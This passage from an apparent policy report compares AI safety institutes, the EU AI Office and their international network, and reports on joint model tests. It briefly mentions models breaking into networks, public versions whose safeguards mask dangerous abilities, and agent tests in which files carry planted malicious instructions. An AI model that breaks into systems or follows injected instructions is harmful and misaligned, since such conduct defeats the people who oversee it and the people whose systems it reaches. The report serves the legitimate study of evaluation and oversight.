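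Araujo and colleagues describe the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three were technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The AI Office was set up at about the same time but has a much broader mandate and can punish companies, so Araujo and colleagues class it as "contemporaneous to the first wave, but distinct".

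They also note that the Office has much in common with the institutes. It has a unit for AI safety, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU in the institutes' international network. It is probably most accurate to call the Office a regulator that contains a small safety institute. The AI Safety unit alone has 38 people, more than the Japanese institute.

The Korean institute opened a month after Araujo and colleagues published their report. The institute fits their description of the first wave, but it works under a ministry that has regulatory powers. The TEFs do not fit the description, because they test ordinary products for the products' developers.

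The categories have become less clear since 2024. The American centre now has the task of resisting foreign regulation, and Japan's government wants its institute to evaluate models itself, although the institute originally ruled out research and development. Araujo and colleagues also expected the EU to depend on Britain and the United States for work on the most advanced models. The AI Office now has stronger rights of access than either country's institute, but has not yet announced an evaluation that used them.

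### Should testing and enforcement be separate?

The main argument for separate bodies is that companies share more with testers who cannot punish them.

This argument assumes that testers need things only the company can provide. That is true of the American model in the example, whose public version doesn't show what it can do. But testers can get what they need from a model with public weights without the company, and a hospital that had bought a triage tool could arrange a test of it without much help from the developer.

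The argument also assumes that companies are more open with a body that has no powers, and there is some evidence for this. OpenAI gave the American centre early access to ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. When the AI Office asked both companies for documents about their models' break-ins, it found their voluntary answers insufficient.

The Korean institute has no power to punish companies, yet they still do not invite it to test unreleased models. Companies probably also consider how skilled an institute's testers are and whether a good relationship with its government is useful. Araujo and colleagues suggest that fear of regulation also helps institutes get access, because companies that refuse it voluntarily risk stronger enforcement later. If so, an institute without enforcement powers gets better access when another part of its government could regulate the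 companies.

Separating testers from enforcers can make companies more open only if the testers keep some information from the enforcers. A company has little reason to confide in an institute that passes everything to a regulator. But if the institute doesn't report a serious danger, the regulator cannot deal with it.

As a compromise, American aviation lets pilots report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons, and the aviation regulator agrees not to use most of these reports to punish them. This would be harder to copy in AI because there are thousands of pilots, but only a few companies develop the most advanced models. A detailed report would often reveal the company even without its name.

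Separating testing from enforcement also has drawbacks. Two bodies need two sets of specialists, which is difficult for Korea, where only six people test models. An enforcer without its own testers has to rely on others to judge whether a company's evidence is good enough.

Araujo and colleagues also say that the first institutes avoided political complications by having no regulatory powers. This has not protected the American centre. According to Transformer, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House that month asking it to let the centre publish its research where possible, and new reports on Chinese models appeared in July.

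The case for separate bodies is therefore fairly weak, but the case for protecting some of the information that companies volunteer is better. The AI Office could, for example, promise not to fine a company solely for an incident that it had reported promptly and in full. The Office could still investigate the danger.

It may be more important to separate the people who write a standard from those who judge whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director has both roles under the executive order, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. The AI Office has a similar problem, since it organises the code of practice and supervises the companies that follow it.

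### Does voluntary testing fail when it matters most?

Critics of voluntary testing argue that a company will refuse a test exactly when its model is dangerous.

A company that expects a bad result has a reason to refuse or delay a test, but there is no well-documented case in the four jurisdictions of a leading developer refusing for this reason. Such refusals could easily stay secret, so this is only weak evidence that they are rare. The closest example is OpenAI's failure to report the RubyGems attack, but that involved a report rather than a test, and reporting was already compulsory.

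Governments can test models with public weights, refuse to buy an untested model or publish a warning, so the critics are also wrong to assume that testers have no other way to get access or influence the company. However, these methods often work too late. The American centre needed no permission to test GLM-5.2, but it published its assessment a month after the release, when nobody could take back the downloaded copies.

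Finally, the argument depends on compulsory testing succeeding where voluntary testing fails, which the EU has not yet shown. The AI Office can order a company to provide a model's weights, but it still needs people who can find the model's dangerous abilities. It must also know what to ask for, because a reluctant company may hand over only what the order lists. Companies have recently promised outside evaluators more access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make the results useful.

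The critics are right about one important case, in which a company keeps its weights private, refuses to cooperate and is about to release a dangerous model. The American centre and the Korean and Japanese institutes could not make the company accept a test. The Commission could, but its power to do so is clear only once the model is on the market.

Compulsory testing also has to start early enough, because an evaluation just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

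### The international network

Ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of working together on AI safety science in the Seoul Statement of Intent of 21 May 2024, published by the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in November 2024 and first met in San Francisco.

The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy supported the Seoul statement but take part only through the EU.

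The United States chaired the network at first. In July 2025, the members elected Oliver Ilott, then director of the British institute, as the next chair (Goo, 2025, *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*). At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

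The new name drops the word "safety" and describes work that members can do together despite their considerable disagreement about regulation. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the American centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". In *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025), the head of the Korean institute said that cooperation remained strong despite the changes in American policy.

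### The joint tests

The members have published three joint tests. They were mainly trying to find out how to test models together.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Unnamed models, labelled A to F |
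| Languages | 14 in one of three benchmarks | 10 | 9 in the tests of leaks and fraud |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, multilingual questions | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, jailbreaking, cyberattacks | Agents that leak data, commit fraud or attack computers |

#### One model, different scores

In the first test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama the same school mathematics problems. Singapore measured 89.9% correct answers and the United States 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the institutes compared their code and traced the differences to how their software read the answers and how long the model could reason. After correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

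The reading test produced a larger gap. The institutes used the F1 score, which combines precision P (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall R (how much of the correct answer it includes):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The British institute measured a score of 73.3% for Llama, the Singaporean institute 77.5% and the American institute 82.7%. The American testers asked the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving their instructions. If a law had set a limit of 80%, Llama would have exceeded it only in the American test. Regulators that use such limits therefore need to specify the testing method as well as the score.

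#### Mistakes by automatic graders

For the second test, the members created 6,000 translated prompts and used another language model to grade the answers. The automatic scores looked fairly similar across languages. But the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that human reviewers disagreed with the scores in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers also found that people could interpret the grading rules differently even within one language.

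In the cybersecurity part, the British institute ran Mistral Large ten times on each of 40 tasks in two languages:

40 × 2 × 10 = 800 runs

It also ran a French set of 13,000 prompts ten times. All the members examined the results with Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, which saved time compared with the first test. They warned readers not to use the results to judge whether a model was fit for release.

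#### Agents in nine languages

The third test covered agents. Its section on data leaks and fraud had about 1,500 tasks, but these were translations of a much smaller set. The datasets that Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *International Joint Testing Exercise* contain 158 distinct tasks, so the nine languages make:

158 × 9 = 1,422 tasks

Some tasks were harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. In a third group, the agent could cause harm by accident, for instance by posting a file that included a password.

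Agents passed about 40% of the English tasks. In their best languages, Model A passed about 57% and Model B about 35%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In the earlier test of ordinary conversations, the highest pass rates were about 99%. English results were slightly better overall, but not for every model and type of task.

An agent could fail a task without causing harm, either by refusing a harmless request or, in some cases, by being unable to use its tools properly. A company that wants to know how often an agent leaks data would need to count those failures separately.

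Two other models judged the agents' behaviour. They disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. If humans pass 40% of tasks and an automatic judge disagrees with them on 23%, the judge's pass rate could be from 17% to 63%. Automatic judges are therefore not yet a safe replacement for people in this kind of test.

#### What the AI Office contributed

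The AI Office's main contribution to the third test was in cybersecurity. Together with Britain and Australia, it ran two open models on two sets of hacking tasks, and it helped analyse the records of what the agents did. In the second test, the European Commission contributed comments and analysis but did not run the models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) presents the work as proof of "deep technical expertise". The work does show that the Office's staff can run technical evaluations, although open models are much easier to obtain than an unreleased model from a company reluctant to share it.

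The three teams allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt. Doubling this limit produced almost no additional successes. One model became less accurate when the testers increased the randomness of its answers, while the other hardly changed. The agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were.

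These findings matter for the AI Office's cases because a company could challenge an evaluation if the test computers were faulty, and the Office could miss a danger if it gave the model too few attempts or tokens.

### Do the institutions use each other's results?

The institutions use each other's methods. In July 2026, the members of NAAIMES met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It builds on American draft guidance, refers to the EU's code of practice and suggests software from Britain and Singapore. It also discusses problems from the joint tests and recommends that evaluators score all models in the same way, record every change to their instructions and check automatic graders against a sample of human judgements.

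The guide would be of limited help with the two products in the example because it covers automated tests of models, mostly of their capabilities, and leaves out agents and attempts to get around safeguards. The American model's break-ins would need an agent test, and the triage tool is a complete system rather than a model alone. Singapore's institute has written separately about testing systems, and the network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

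There is less evidence that members rely on each other's results. Britain and the United States cooperate most closely, having agreed to share research and model testing and jointly assessed Kimi K3. In July 2026, the Canadian and Korean institutes also agreed to cooperate (Khan, 2026, *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*). The Commission has not announced using another institute's results in an AI Act case.

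In the example, if the American centre told the AI Office that the new model could break into networks, the Office could ask the company for documents and then run its own test. But the centre would probably hesitate to supply evidence that could lead to a European fine, given its instructions on foreign regulation. Its agreement with the company might also require confidentiality.

Christoph suggests that other countries' regulators could, in turn, build on what companies tell the EU. The Korean institute, for instance, could learn from a company's Model Report that safeguards in the public version mask a dangerous ability, and ask for a version without them. The company would first have to agree to share the report, or the Commission would have to publish a useful summary, which the EU's rules do not require.
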